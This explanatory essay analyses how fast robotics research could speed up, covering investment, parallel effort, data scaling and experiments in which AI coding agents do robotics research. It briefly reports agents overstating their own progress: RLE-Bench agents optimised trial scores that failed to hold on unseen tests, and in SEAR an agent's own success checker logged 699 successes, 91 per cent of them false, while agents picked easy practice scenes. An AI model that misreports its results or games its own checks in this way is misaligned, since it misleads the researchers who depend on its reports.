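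Investors could lose their money even if robotics advanced quickly. A start-up can train engineers, publish a useful method and bring down the price of a motor before it goes bankrupt, and its competitors keep those benefits. Brooks's prediction that investors will have regrets is therefore weak evidence that progress will be slow. His claim about universities matters more, because it implies that companies are spending most of the money on the wrong approach. His main objection is that companies train robots on videos of people at work, which contain no information about touch. If he is right, spending more on the same approach will do little to improve dexterity.

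Extra money may also add fewer researchers than its size suggests, because experienced roboticists are scarce and companies that compete for them push up salaries. A professor who joins a start-up may get better equipment but does not add a researcher to the field. Brooks warns that universities can no longer afford to collect training data on the scale that companies do, so some researchers who stay there may be able to do less.

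The estimates of λ, which measures how well research effort works in parallel, give a rough idea of the loss. Investment in humanoids and robot AI models rose about twentyfold between 2023 and 2025. If λ were 0.14, the value GATE uses for spending on software research, that increase would make progress only 1.5 times as fast. If the money had bought twenty times as many researchers and λ were 0.4, as for the chess program Stockfish, progress would be 3.3 times as fast. Neither value comes from robotics, but with either one, progress would speed up far less than funding grew.

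Money helps least with work that has to happen in order. Suppose a company wants to show that a robot's hip joint lasts 10,000 hours. A test that runs day and night takes almost 14 months. With ten times the budget, the company can test ten designs at once, or ten copies of one design to learn how much their lifetimes vary, but each joint still needs almost 14 months to reach 10,000 hours. Engineers can shorten some tests by using heavier loads or higher temperatures, provided the parts still fail the same way they do in normal use. Safety certification has a similar limit, because assessors need a finished design and a later change may mean repeating some tests.

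Money should therefore help most when engineers don't know which of many designs will work and can test them all at once, and least when every design has to improve through one long trial after another.

### A jump in effort or lasting growth

Today's robots can't yet do much, so their limited sales are unsurprising, and incentives will grow as the robots improve. Denain and Rivière note that humanoid makers have invested little in automated production lines because demand hasn't required them, but may invest more once the robots become more useful. Sales would then pay for research that improves the robots, which would increase sales and fund further research.

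Humanoid makers would need far larger sales than they have today to sustain this loop. If they spent 10 per cent of their revenue on research, they would need about $61 billion of sales a year to replace the $6.1 billion that investors provided in 2025. That is nearly 300 times the revenue of the listed Chinese maker. Until sales grow that much, research depends mostly on investors' expectations, governments and the profits of large technology companies.

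The loop might also start late and then strengthen quickly. A robot that fails at one task in twenty may need a person to watch it all day, so it saves the customer almost nothing. If the failure rate fell to one in a thousand, one person could look after many robots, and sales might rise sharply after years of research with no apparent commercial return.

A one-time jump in research effort raises the growth rate only temporarily, so exponential growth in robotics would depend on what happens to effort after the present rise. If effort kept growing by 20 per cent a year, with λ at 0.4 and φ at 0.5, technology would eventually grow by about 16 per cent a year and double every four to five years.

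Western robotics investment outside driverless vehicles rose by an average of 20 per cent a year between 2021 and 2025, but most of the increase came in the last two years. Total robotics investment fell by 55 per cent between 2021 and 2023 before recovering. Investment in humanoids and robot AI models looks much more like a jump, rising nearly sevenfold in 2024 and threefold in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach about $1.5 trillion in 2030, over 70 times what all Western robotics companies raised in 2025. Investors won't sustain that pace for long without enormous sales.

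The jump in funding is continuing, with Chinese funding still growing fivefold in the first half of 2026. Driverless vehicles have attracted even more money. Investment in them reached $23.3 billion by late April, compared with $10.2 billion in all of 2025, according to S&P Global figures reported by Vidal and Gupta (2026). Most of that came from a single Waymo funding round, and the pace of deals hardly changed from the previous year. These sums are evidence of a very large rise in spending over about three years, but they don't show whether research effort will keep growing for the decades that long-run exponential progress would require.

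## What AI systems already do in robotics research

Extra money can't quickly produce more experienced roboticists, but AI systems might do part of their work. Since 2025 several research groups have tested this by having language models program robots, run training experiments and, most recently, design simple machines. Most of these studies measure whether an AI system can do a job, and only a few measure how much time it saves, which matters more for the pace of research.

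### Programming an unfamiliar robot

In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran one of the few speed comparisons, which its *Project Fetch* (2025) describes. Eight employees, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make four-legged robots fetch a beach ball. Four, chosen at random, could use Anthropic's language model Claude, and the other four had only the internet. Each team had to connect a laptop to its robot, read the camera and the lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), write a program to steer the robot, track its position, and finally make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

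The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. It gained most of its lead while connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest way to connect because it believed incorrect information online, and went back to it only after the organisers gave it a hint. But that team was faster at writing a steering program and at tracking the robot's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. Neither robot managed to fetch the ball by itself.

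The hint probably made Claude's advantage look smaller than it was. But all the participants used Claude every day at work, so the team without it may have done worse than programmers who had never relied on it. With only one team on each side, differences between the people could also explain much of the result.

Ten months later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported a second phase with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. The model worked alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task. The model's times are averages of three trials.

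| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Those four and one more | Did not finish | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

On the four shared tasks, Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the people who had used an older Claude, and 38 times as fast as the people without it. The older model, Opus 4.1, couldn't do the work alone in 2025 because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve Claude's robotics skills between the two models, so the improvement came from general progress in AI, which increased the research effort available to robotics.

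Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball, but couldn't control the push well enough to bring the ball back. People using a hand-held controller had learned to do this with some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it automatically. Nobody timed that researcher on the four easier tasks, so the 19-fold gain is only over beginners. An expert who knew the robot might have needed far less than three hours. None of the tasks required anyone to program how the robot's legs move.

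The effect on a whole project depends on how much of it is work like this. By Amdahl's law, a 19-fold gain on 20 per cent of a project makes the project only about 1.2 times as fast. The same gain on 60 per cent makes it about 2.3 times as fast. Connecting to a robot is probably a small share of most projects, because a laboratory does it once and may then use the robot for years. Writing and correcting software is a larger share. Once AI does these jobs quickly, any large further gain would require AI to take over other parts of the work.

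### Running training experiments

Training a policy is one such part. Researchers choose a training method, run it, look at how the robot fails, change something and run it again. Many use reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. The researcher decides what earns the reward, and a poor choice can teach a robot to stand still because standing still is safe.

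In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) let a coding agent based on Claude do most of this work for a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk over rough ground at a commanded speed. The researchers set the broad direction, such as which training methods to tune. The agent read the results, changed the rewards, started new runs on four graphics processors and stopped runs that had frozen. It ran more than 70 experiments in 14 rounds.

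Some of the agent's most useful work was finding faults. When the simulator kept freezing, the agent tested several possible causes, such as the number of simulated robots, before tracing the problem to ground with boxes and stair-like shapes. Switching to smoother ground let it complete long runs. It then copied four reward terms from published code and adjusted how much each one counted.

The best policy's speed error fell from 0.38 in the third round to 0.29 in the eighth and 0.263 in the twelfth. The last two rounds brought no improvement. The robot had an easier course after the sixth round, which may explain part of the early gain. The later slowdown is a small example of progress becoming harder with constant effort. However, the agent was adjusting one set-up, and a new training method might have restarted progress. Khandelwal and Gupta didn't have people attempt the same project,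 so the study doesn't measure a speed-up.

*RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 combinations of language models and agent software on 51 simulated robotics tasks. In one group of tasks, the agents had four hours to train vision-language-action models and could request trial scores as they worked. In 29 of 36 sessions, the final policy scored higher than the first one the agent tested.

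The agents mainly improved what they could measure. When the final test resembled the trials, the trial and final scores were within five points of each other. When the final test included disturbances the agents had never seen, the final score was 19 points lower than the trial score on one set of tasks and 41 points lower on another. Several agents made up disturbances to practise with, but none closed the gap. An agent that runs thousands of experiments could therefore report rapid progress while the robot became only slightly more reliable in conditions it had not practised in.

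### Experiments on real robots

A simulator can return every object to its place instantly and knows exactly where everything is. On a real robot, a person usually has to put the objects back after each attempt and judge whether it succeeded. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, developed a system that lets coding agents run this cycle on two-armed robots. The researchers were from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. The cycle has four steps:

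1. Reset: the robot puts the objects back in a starting position. It often starts just before the hardest part of the task, for example with a pin already above its hole.
2. Run: the robot attempts the task with its current policy, while the system records the camera images and the robot's movements.
3. Verify: a program that the agent wrote decides whether the attempt succeeded. For pins, it combines the camera image, the height of the gripper and the force on it.
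4. Revise: the agent studies the recordings, looks for ideas in published research and changes the training code or the policy. The next attempt then tests the change.

People have to prepare each task before the agent can work alone. They record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts, specify how accurate and fast the verification must be, and judge whether the agent's reset and verification programs work. They do this once per task, and every robot can use the result.

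This preparation could still take a lot of work if a robot has to learn hundreds of tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a 2026 review of such systems, points out that instructions for physical tasks usually leave out details such as how far a drawer must open or what counts as safe completion. Someone has to decide these details before a program can check the result.

Better models may need less help from a robot's ready-made commands. According to *Embodied First Exam* (2026), the success of coding agents depends on how much these commands do for them. Ma and colleagues found that most models did better with extra tools for recognising objects and planning grasps. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did well with only basic commands and sensor readings, and sometimes did slightly worse with the extra tools.

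The agents in the ENPIRE experiments developed policies that succeeded 99 per cent of the time on several tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block into position, putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. On the pin task, they reached a near-perfect policy faster than an earlier method did, even though that method used human help during training.

In the 99 per cent figure, the robot counts as successful if it finishes the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on each try 44 per cent of the time would reach 99 per cent within eight, because 1 − 0.56⁸ is about 0.99. The tries aren't independent, since the robot can see what went wrong and correct it. Xiao and colleagues rightly argue that such recovery matters for practical use, but a robot that needs several tries is slow, and some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, don't allow another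 try.

The block-pushing task also shows how much harder it is to control a real robot than a simulated one. The researchers tested three coding agents, which used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three solved the task in simulation, two of them within about two hours, but only one solved it on the real robot. The agents wrote rules for the robot instead of training a neural network. Friction and contact varied between attempts and between robots, so a rule that worked once might not work again. For the later tasks, the researchers encouraged the agents to combine written rules with neural networks.

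### What more robots add

Xiao and colleagues also measured how much faster the work went with more robots. Each robot had its own agent, and the agents shared their code and results. On the block task, the time to reach the target score fell from about five hours with one robot to about two hours with eight. On the pin task, it fell from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

These times give a rough value for λ, the exponent for parallel research effort. Eight times as many robots and agents made the block task 2.5 times as fast. If speed rises in proportion to the number of robots to the power λ, then:

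8^λ = 5/2, so λ = ln 2.5 / ln 8 ≈ 0.44

The pin task gives a value of about 0.4. Both are close to the estimate for Stockfish.

The agreement may be a coincidence. The times are rounded, and small errors in them change λ a lot. If the true times for the block task were 4.5 and 2.25 hours, λ would be 0.33. A different formula also fits the experiment's times of five hours with one robot and two hours with eight. In this formula, about 1.6 hours of the work can't be divided among robots, and the remaining 3.4 hours are divided equally. With 64 robots, the λ formula predicts 0.8 hours, while this one predicts just over 1.6 hours, and adding more robots would never bring the time below 1.6.

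Thousands of agents working across a whole research field might duplicate less of each other's work than eight agents working on one task for an afternoon, because they could work on different problems. They might also find it harder to keep track of each other's results.

Coordinating eight agents was already inefficient. Token use, meaning the amount of text the models read and wrote, rose faster than the number of robots, especially between four and eight. The robots also spent a larger share of the time idle, partly because the agents were reading about each other's experiments. Some of this waiting came from the AI rather than the physical work, so faster models could reduce it.

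A few ideas accounted for most of the progress on the pin task. One change to the training method raised the average success rate by 10.8 percentage points, while two later adjustments added 0.9 and 1.3 points. The later ideas weren't necessarily worse, because a success rate has less room to rise as it approaches 100 per cent. The agents also wrote down what they had learned, and those notes helped agents succeed on a new task, fitting a graphics card into a computer. This is a small example of past progress making later research easier.

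### Learning or trying more often

If an agent tries a task many times and keeps its best result, its score will rise even if it learns nothing. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the company Luma AI designed a study to separate the effect of learning from that of repeated attempts. They tested seven language models on 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones, using more than four years of agent running time in total.

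The agents could write a program that controlled the robot without them, choose each of the robot's actions live, or train a vision-language-action model. They could also save useful code and notes in a library for later tasks. The study included a check for each way a score could rise without learning.

| Other reason for a higher score | Check |
|---|---|
| More attempts | One long session against the best of three sessions a third as long, and runs with and without the library |
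| Familiar tasks | Starting positions, tasks and simulators that the agent had not practised on |
| Information that a real robot would not have | A separate program that scored the finished policy |
| Luck | Three repeats of most runs |
| A larger budget | Equal development time |

Whether one long session worked better than several short ones depended on how soon a model first succeeded. On the hardest simulated tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol typically first succeeded after 21 minutes. The best of its three 40-minute sessions scored 48.5 per cent, slightly more than the 46.9 per cent it scored in one two-hour session. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 needed almost an hour and a half for its first success. It scored 30.1 per cent with one long session and 6.4 per cent with three short ones, most of which ended before it had a working program.

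The library helped most when a model succeeded sometimes but not reliably. It raised scores by an average of 12 percentage points where the model had scored between 30 and 80 per cent without it. Above 80 per cent the gain was less than one point, because there was little room to improve. Below 30 per cent it was three points, because the models saved little worth using.

Agents could also learn from each other's libraries. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9 per cent on the hardest tasks without a library and 42.4 per cent with its own, but 60.6 per cent with one that Claude Opus 5 had written. If one agent's discoveries can help many others, the same research effort should produce more progress than if every agent had to start from scratch.

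Mistakes spread the same way. One agent wrote a program to check whether it had put an object in the right place, and later sessions kept using the program. It reported 699 successes, but 91 per cent were false, so the agent often stopped when it should have tried again. That run scored 4.6 per cent overall, while two otherwise identical runs scored 15.5 and 23.6 per cent.

Success also fell as the tests became less like the practice tasks. Across several groups of tasks, programs written by Claude Opus 5 scored 88 per cent on new starting positions, 60 per cent when the scene or hardware changed, 33 per cent on new tasks and 29 per cent on new tasks in another simulator. General skills such as grasping transferred best, while solutions the agent had written for a single task rarely helped with other tasks.

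Even the simulated scores may overstate performance on real robots. In most of its runs on the hardest tasks, Opus 5 read the shapes of objects from the simulator's files. The researchers allowed this, but a real robot has no such file for an object on a kitchen table.

### New scenes and live control

In the physical tests, each agent practised for up to 12 hours per task on a two-armed robot. The tasks were putting a banana in a bowl, pushing a T-shaped block into place, setting a cup upright, stacking cubes and spelling a word with letters. An operator then set up new scenes for the final test. The scores below include half credit for partial success and, for stacking, credit based on the tower's height.

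| Model | Running a finished program | Acting live |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | – |

GPT-6 Astra did more than twice as well when it could look at the scene and choose each action as it did when its finished program ran the robot. It often saw a mistake in a new camera image and corrected it, which the program couldn't do. Fable 5.1 did no better with live control, probably because it still wrote scripts for nearly all of the robot's actions.

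A typical attempt took 12.8 minutes under live control and 3.8 minutes with a finished program. If Astra's scores are treated as success rates, a robot would complete about four tasks an hour with Astra in control and between six and seven with Astra's program. The program would fail far more often, and someone would have to clean up after the failures. The exact percentages are uncertain because the comparison used one practice run per model and only five scenes per task for live control.

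An agent could get the benefits of both by exploring live and then saving what works as a program. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reports real-robot experiments in which coding agents built up skills this way, and the finished programs ran without further decisions by the agent. That would remove the delay on tasks the agent had already learned, but a new situation might still require the slow method.

Success in practice did not reliably predict success in the new scenes. Six of the practice runs on the physical robot ended because the agent had succeeded ten times in a row. Only one of the six resulting programs succeeded in all ten of the operator's scenes, and two succeeded in just four.

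The main reason was that the agents set up their own practice scenes and rarely made them difficult. In the block-pushing task, Opus 5 had to turn the block by more than 90 degrees in only 10 of 64 practice starts, but in 6 of the operator's 10 scenes. An agent that chooses its own practice can therefore stop practicing before it encounters the hard cases.

Wang and colleagues examined all 116 failures and partial successes and found that none of the scenes was physically impossible. In 87 of them, the program had stopped at a limit or followed a rule that the agent itself had set, often after a single bad trial. Fable 5.1, for example, set the arm's maximum reach at 49 centimetres, although the arm could reach 56 with the gripper tilted. Poor experiments caused these failures, so better AI could probably prevent many of them without new hardware.

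Some newer systems test their assumptions. When it isn't clear why a robot failed, the system in *RoboAuto* (2026) forms competing explanations and designs physical experiments to decide between them. It did better than an earlier coding agent and a vision-language-action model on three long real-robot tasks that required precise movements.

The SEAR researchers also connected Fable 5.1 to a robot hand with 22 joints. Within two and a half hours, the agent learned to type numbers on a keypad at more than five keys a second. This is impressive for so little practice, but the keys stay in one place and the movement repeats, so the result doesn't show that the agent could use the hand to button a shirt or pick up an unfamiliar tool.

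### Designing the machine

In all of these experiments, people had already designed and built the robots. Ma and colleagues included mechanical design in their simulated tests. In one task, agents had to design a wheeled base for several robot arms so that the arms could reach every point on a shelf without the base tipping over. Most of the designs were structurally valid, but none of the nine models received credit for stability with the most difficult arm. The agents met the requirements they could check easily but missed how the arm's weight would affect the base.

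*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots designed by AI agents work in reality. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked four coding agents to design small robots that could cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap, a narrow bridge and a rope. The agents used toy-like bricks, standard motors and, in some tests, a 3D-printable part of their own design. When one of these designs worked in simulation, the researchers built it by hand and tried it on a real course.

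Fifteen designs worked in simulation, but in early tests none crossed its real course in 44 attempts. Tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears lost contact. An agent then asked for measurements of the real parts and compared videos of the failures with the simulation. One kind of connecting pin, for instance, could resist less than a fifth of the twisting force assumed in the simulation.

With the corrected simulator, 66 per cent of the new designs that worked in simulation also worked in reality. The figure was 77 per cent for easy obstacles and 42 per cent for the hardest. The researchers then showed the agents videos of the failures on the easy and medium obstacles. After one redesign, the share of designs that worked on those obstacles rose from 73 to 93 per cent. The agents had seen each failure on the same course, so the increase measures how well they can repair a design, not how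 well their next design would work.

The agents had more trouble combining requirements. When they could design a separate robot for each of the ten easy obstacles, all four agents got robots across at least nine. When they had to design one robot for all ten, no agent's robot crossed more than six. The robot needs a long reach to get over a wall, for example, but has to be narrow to cross a narrow bridge. A general-purpose humanoid has to meet many more conflicting requirements, and its parts must also last for years.

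The experiment also shows how physical work can limit the speed at which AI agents develop robots. The agents ran 16,427 simulations, while people spent an estimated 240 hours building, repairing and testing 135 robots, or almost two hours per robot. Faster agents would not have reduced those hours, but a better simulator could, because the researchers would build fewer designs that fail. Robots might also eventually do the assembly. Nehme and colleagues didn't ask human engineers to do the same tasks, so nobody knows whether the agents saved any time overall.

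### Which parts of research have become faster

| Part of the research | What agents have done | Evidence of a speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting to robots and writing simple control programs | Finished several basic tasks alone | 19 times as fast as beginners with an older model |
| Tuning policies in simulation | Ran dozens of experiments with human direction | No comparison with people |
| Improving policies on real robots | Learned several tasks after human preparation | Faster than one earlier method on one task |
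| Designing simple machines | Crossed most easy obstacles with robots made of standard parts | No comparison with people |
| Designing new motors, gearboxes, hands and touch sensors | Not part of any of these studies | None |
| Testing wear, safety and manufacturing | Not part of any of these studies | None |

The best evidence of a speed-up is for software, but it comes from very short tasks. None of the studies compared a complete robotics project that used AI with a similar one that didn't. Such a comparison would have to include the time people spend preparing tasks, checking results, repairing robots and waiting for parts.

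The untested work could matter more than its share of today's projects suggests. Suppose a project has five parts that each take the same time, and AI makes first one part, then a second, and so on, 19 times as fast. The table shows the effect on the whole project.

| Parts that AI has sped up | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the whole project | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 2.3 times | 4.1 times | 19 times |

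The last part brings by far the largest gain. If AI took over one part a year, research would speed up by a larger percentage each year, and for a while robotics could appear to grow faster than exponentially. The acceleration would end once AI had taken over every part it could. If the fifth part were a durability test that nobody could shorten, research would level off at about four times its original speed.

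## Whether robots can get enough training data

The coding agents in those experiments mostly wrote programs or tuned policies for a single task. Companies that want one robot to do many jobs usually train large neural networks, which need a great many examples of physical work. If people can only record these examples slowly, faster AI researchers will soon run short of training data.

Developers of language models could collect trillions of words that people had put on the internet over decades for their own reasons. That text was already in the right form for training, because a language model learns by predicting the next word and the text itself supplies that word. A robot policy has to predict the next movement from what the robot senses, so it needs camera images together with the movements that followed, and almost nobody had a reason to record those. *From folding boxes to fixing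 vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* points out that robot developers have no comparable source of good data on how people handle objects.

Robots can learn some things from internet data. In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, a large model trained on web text and images as well as robot data. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which a robot running RT-2 moved a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she appeared nowhere in its robot data. The model had learned what she looked like from the web, but it still needed robot data to learn how to grip and move a can.

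### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the size of the shortage in a Science Robotics editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025). He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. (At 250 words a minute, day and night, that is about 13 trillion words.) The largest robot dataset then reported held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as the vision-language model's would take about 100,000 years.

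Data collection has already sped up, though this calculation assumes it never will. The robotics company Generalist had 270,000 hours (31 years) of recordings by November 2025 and was adding over 10,000 hours a week, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. By April 2026 it had over half a million hours. In August Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on over a million hours (114 years) of video, and Nature Will (2026) announced another in October.

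A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours. The largest of these collections would have to double about ten more times to reach that, which would take about ten years if it doubled every year. If Generalist instead kept adding 10,000 hours a week, it would take over 1,600 years.

Goldberg might not count these hours, because they mostly show people at work, and he wants video combined with a robot's motion commands. Generalist said in November 2025 that robotics was "no longer limited by data". Two months later, in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), Goldberg still described a massive shortage.

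The calculation also assumes that a robot model needs as much data as a current language model. GPT-3, which in 2020 could already do many tasks without special training, learned from 300 billion tokens, or word fragments. Reading that many at the same speed would take only about 1,700 years. Goldberg, however, expects robots to need more data than language models, because he thinks physical skills are more complex than language.

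The size of the gap also depends on the unit. Measured in time, the text that the largest language models have read is about 25,000 times as much as a four-year-old's experience. In computer data, though, the child has seen 50 times as much as the models have read, according to an estimate by the AI researcher Yann LeCun quoted in Scientific American. Neither unit is ideal, since an hour of video contains far more data than an hour of reading, but much of the video repeats from one moment to the next.

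Goldberg accepts that training on large amounts of data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and mainly disputes when. He doesn't predict a wait of 100,000 years, but in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he rules out humanoid surgeons and butlers within two, five or even ten years.

### Teleoperation and robots' own trials

A teleoperation recording includes camera images from several angles and the position of every joint. The recorded movements are the robot's own, so a policy can copy them directly. But the operator often can't feel what the robot touches, may see the scene poorly and has to cope with a delay. Generalist says these problems make the movements slower and less fluid than a person's own.

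Goldberg told The Robot Report that eight hours of such work produces at most eight hours of data. Recording 877 million hours would take about 440,000 people working full-time for a year, or 44,000 for ten years. If each hour cost $20 for the operator and the equipment, the total would be about $17.5 billion. That is nearly three times what investors put into Western humanoid and robot-AI companies in 2025, but less than they put into Western robotics as a whole. At that assumed price, investors could fund enough recording to close the gap in hours within a decade. Finding enough different homes, workplaces and objects to record might be harder.

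Robots can also collect data by attempting tasks on their own. The recordings include failures and corrections, and the robot can become better than its teachers. Generalist's GEN-1 model, for example, learned to finish some tasks faster than the people who had demonstrated them. The method works poorly for tasks far beyond the robot's ability, because the robot has no successful attempts to learn from.

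Physical trials take up robots and can break things, whereas a language model can fail at a maths problem thousands of times at little cost. Google built an "arm farm", where robot arms attempted tasks around the clock, but later closed it, according to Inference Magazine. The ENPIRE experiments showed that coding agents can now do some of the work of resetting trials and checking results, which reduces the labour per trial. But each trial still takes as long as the robot needs to move.

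### Simulation and world models

A policy can train thousands of times faster in a simulator than in reality, and the computer records every position and force without error. Simulation mainly requires computing power and the work of building realistic scenes. Goldberg agrees that simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips.

He considers simulation unreliable for handling objects. When a gripper picks up a glass, the points of contact keep changing, soft materials deform slightly, and friction depends on microscopic features of both surfaces. Engineers can hardly measure these details, let alone simulate them accurately, and an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop the glass. A policy may therefore learn movements that work only in the simulator.

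General AI models have started to help build scenes. For its newest robot model, Google DeepMind filmed real scenes and had its language model Gemini 4 Argon generate thousands of simulated trials from them. Progress in general AI thus directly increased the supply of robot data. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that robots can now learn new tasks in weeks instead of months. But the robots also learned from real demonstrations, so the faster learning doesn't show how much the simulated trials contributed.

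Researchers are also training world models, neural networks that learn from video to predict what will happen next, so nobody has to program the physics. Genie 2, an early example from DeepMind, could turn a picture into a three-dimensional world that stayed consistent for up to a minute. According to Inference Magazine, it is much easier to imagine such models helping with planning and coarse movements than with fine motor control.

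Simulated examples can also be useful after training. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that had never trained on simulated data but could do some simple tasks on a real robot after a single simulated demonstration of each. For these tasks, the simulation only had to show the model what to do, not reproduce every contact accurately.

### Recordings of people

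YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video by Goldberg's count, and much of it shows people cooking, folding laundry or stacking cups. This footage covers far more kinds of work than any robot dataset, but it contains no information about touch, and computers can't recover exact finger movements from a flat image. Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to solve that problem in the foreseeable future.

Some companies have avoided part of the problem by making new recordings. Generalist has people do manual work wearing "data hands", pincers that record images and small hand movements. Because the pincers resemble a robot's gripper, a robot can copy their movements more easily than those of bare fingers. The devices are cheap and the work can be useful in itself, so an hour of data could cost much less than an hour of teleoperation. But a pincer can't record everything that five fingers do, and the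 model still has to learn how to move a real robot.

Dyna Robotics uses only first-person video, filmed with wearable cameras. Its DYNA-2 model learns to predict both the next image and the next action. The company says that training on more of this video raised the success rate on precise manufacturing tasks from 20 per cent to between 80 and 90 per cent, with no change in the later task-specific training. It also says that 13 minutes of extra data were enough for a pair of five-fingered robot hands to twist open a bottle cap. These claims come from a press release, but if they are true, Goldberg was too pessimistic about learning from video.

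Data on touch is much scarcer. DeepMind's newest model also learned from a dataset with 5,000 hours of touch recordings, about a hundredth the size of Generalist's collection.

### What more data buys

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how robot policies that learn by copying demonstrations improve with more data. The researchers varied the number of objects and environments in the training data, then tested each policy on new ones. Performance approximately followed a power law, in which multiplying the number of objects or environments by a given factor always changes the result by the same proportion. But when the objects and environments stayed the same, adding demonstrations produced no clear power law. A thousand recordings from one kitchen may therefore teach a robot much less than ten recordings from each of a hundred kitchens.

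For one task, arranging a computer mouse, the researchers predicted that a policy would need training data from 1,191 different pairs of environment and object to score 0.99 in unfamiliar settings. A single company could collect that much data. But each power law was fitted to only six data points, too few to show whether errors would eventually stop falling.

Generalist tested the same idea on a much larger scale with its GEN-0 model in 2025. It trained copies of the model on different amounts of general data, gave each the same further training on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well they predicted the next movement. More general data reduced the error on all 16 sets and raised success rates in blind comparisons on real robots. Models with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) soon stopped improving, while models with 6 or 7 billion kept improving, so more data helps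 only if the network is large enough.

The company fitted its results to this formula:

L = (D_c / D)^α

L is the prediction error, D is the number of recorded movement sequences, and D_c is a constant. The exponent α (alpha) measures how quickly the error falls as data grows. To divide the error by m, a company needs m^(1/α) times as much data. Generalist didn't state α with the formula, so the table shows several possible values.

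| α | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it by 90% | Time to halve it if data doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times | 10 years |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 2,150 times | 3.3 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 2 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 1 year |

If a company collects the same number of hours of data every year, each halving of the error takes longer than the last. If α is 0.5, the error after one year halves by year 4, again by year 16 and again by year 64. For the error to keep halving at regular intervals, the total amount of data has to grow exponentially.

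Data collection could still grow a lot. If ten million workers wore recording devices full-time, they would produce about 20 billion hours a year, or 20,000 times as much as DYNA-2's million hours. That would reduce the error about 20-fold if α is 0.3, and about 140-fold if α is 0.5. After that, collection could hardly keep doubling for long, because the number of workers is limited.

The formula also leaves out data quality. Generalist found that quality and variety mattered more than volume. When it compared eight training datasets, the prediction error on dexterous tasks was nearly 5 per cent higher with the worst than with the best. With α at 0.1, a company would need almost 60 per cent more data to make up that difference. Better training methods can also reduce the amount of data needed, so AI researchers could speed up progress even if companies didn't collect data any faster.

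### What the newest models can do

Generalist's results from April 2026 suggest that such improvements can matter more than volume. The table shows success rates on three tasks.

| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

From GEN-0 to GEN-1, the average failure rate fell from 36 to 1 per cent, while general data only roughly doubled. If failures followed the formula above, doubling the data would halve them even with α at 1, so most of the gain must have come from elsewhere. Generalist also credits more computing power, better algorithms and learning from the robot's own experience. Each GEN-1 result needed only about an hour of robot data. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99 per cent success on every task it tried, and that some jobs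 need even higher reliability.

Generalist's latest model, GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, needs even less data for a new task. On ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59 per cent of the time after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. With five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, it reached 83 per cent. Its general training had run for over eight months, and its prediction error was still falling. But Generalist says skills learned from a single demonstration are more brittle than those learned through further training.

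Physical Intelligence, another company that trains general models for robots, reported that its π0.7 model transferred a skill between machines. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the model folded clothes with two industrial arms that it had trained on for other tasks, after seeing folding demonstrations only on much smaller, hobby-grade arms. If skills generally transfer this well, companies could combine data from many kinds of robot instead of starting again with each new design.

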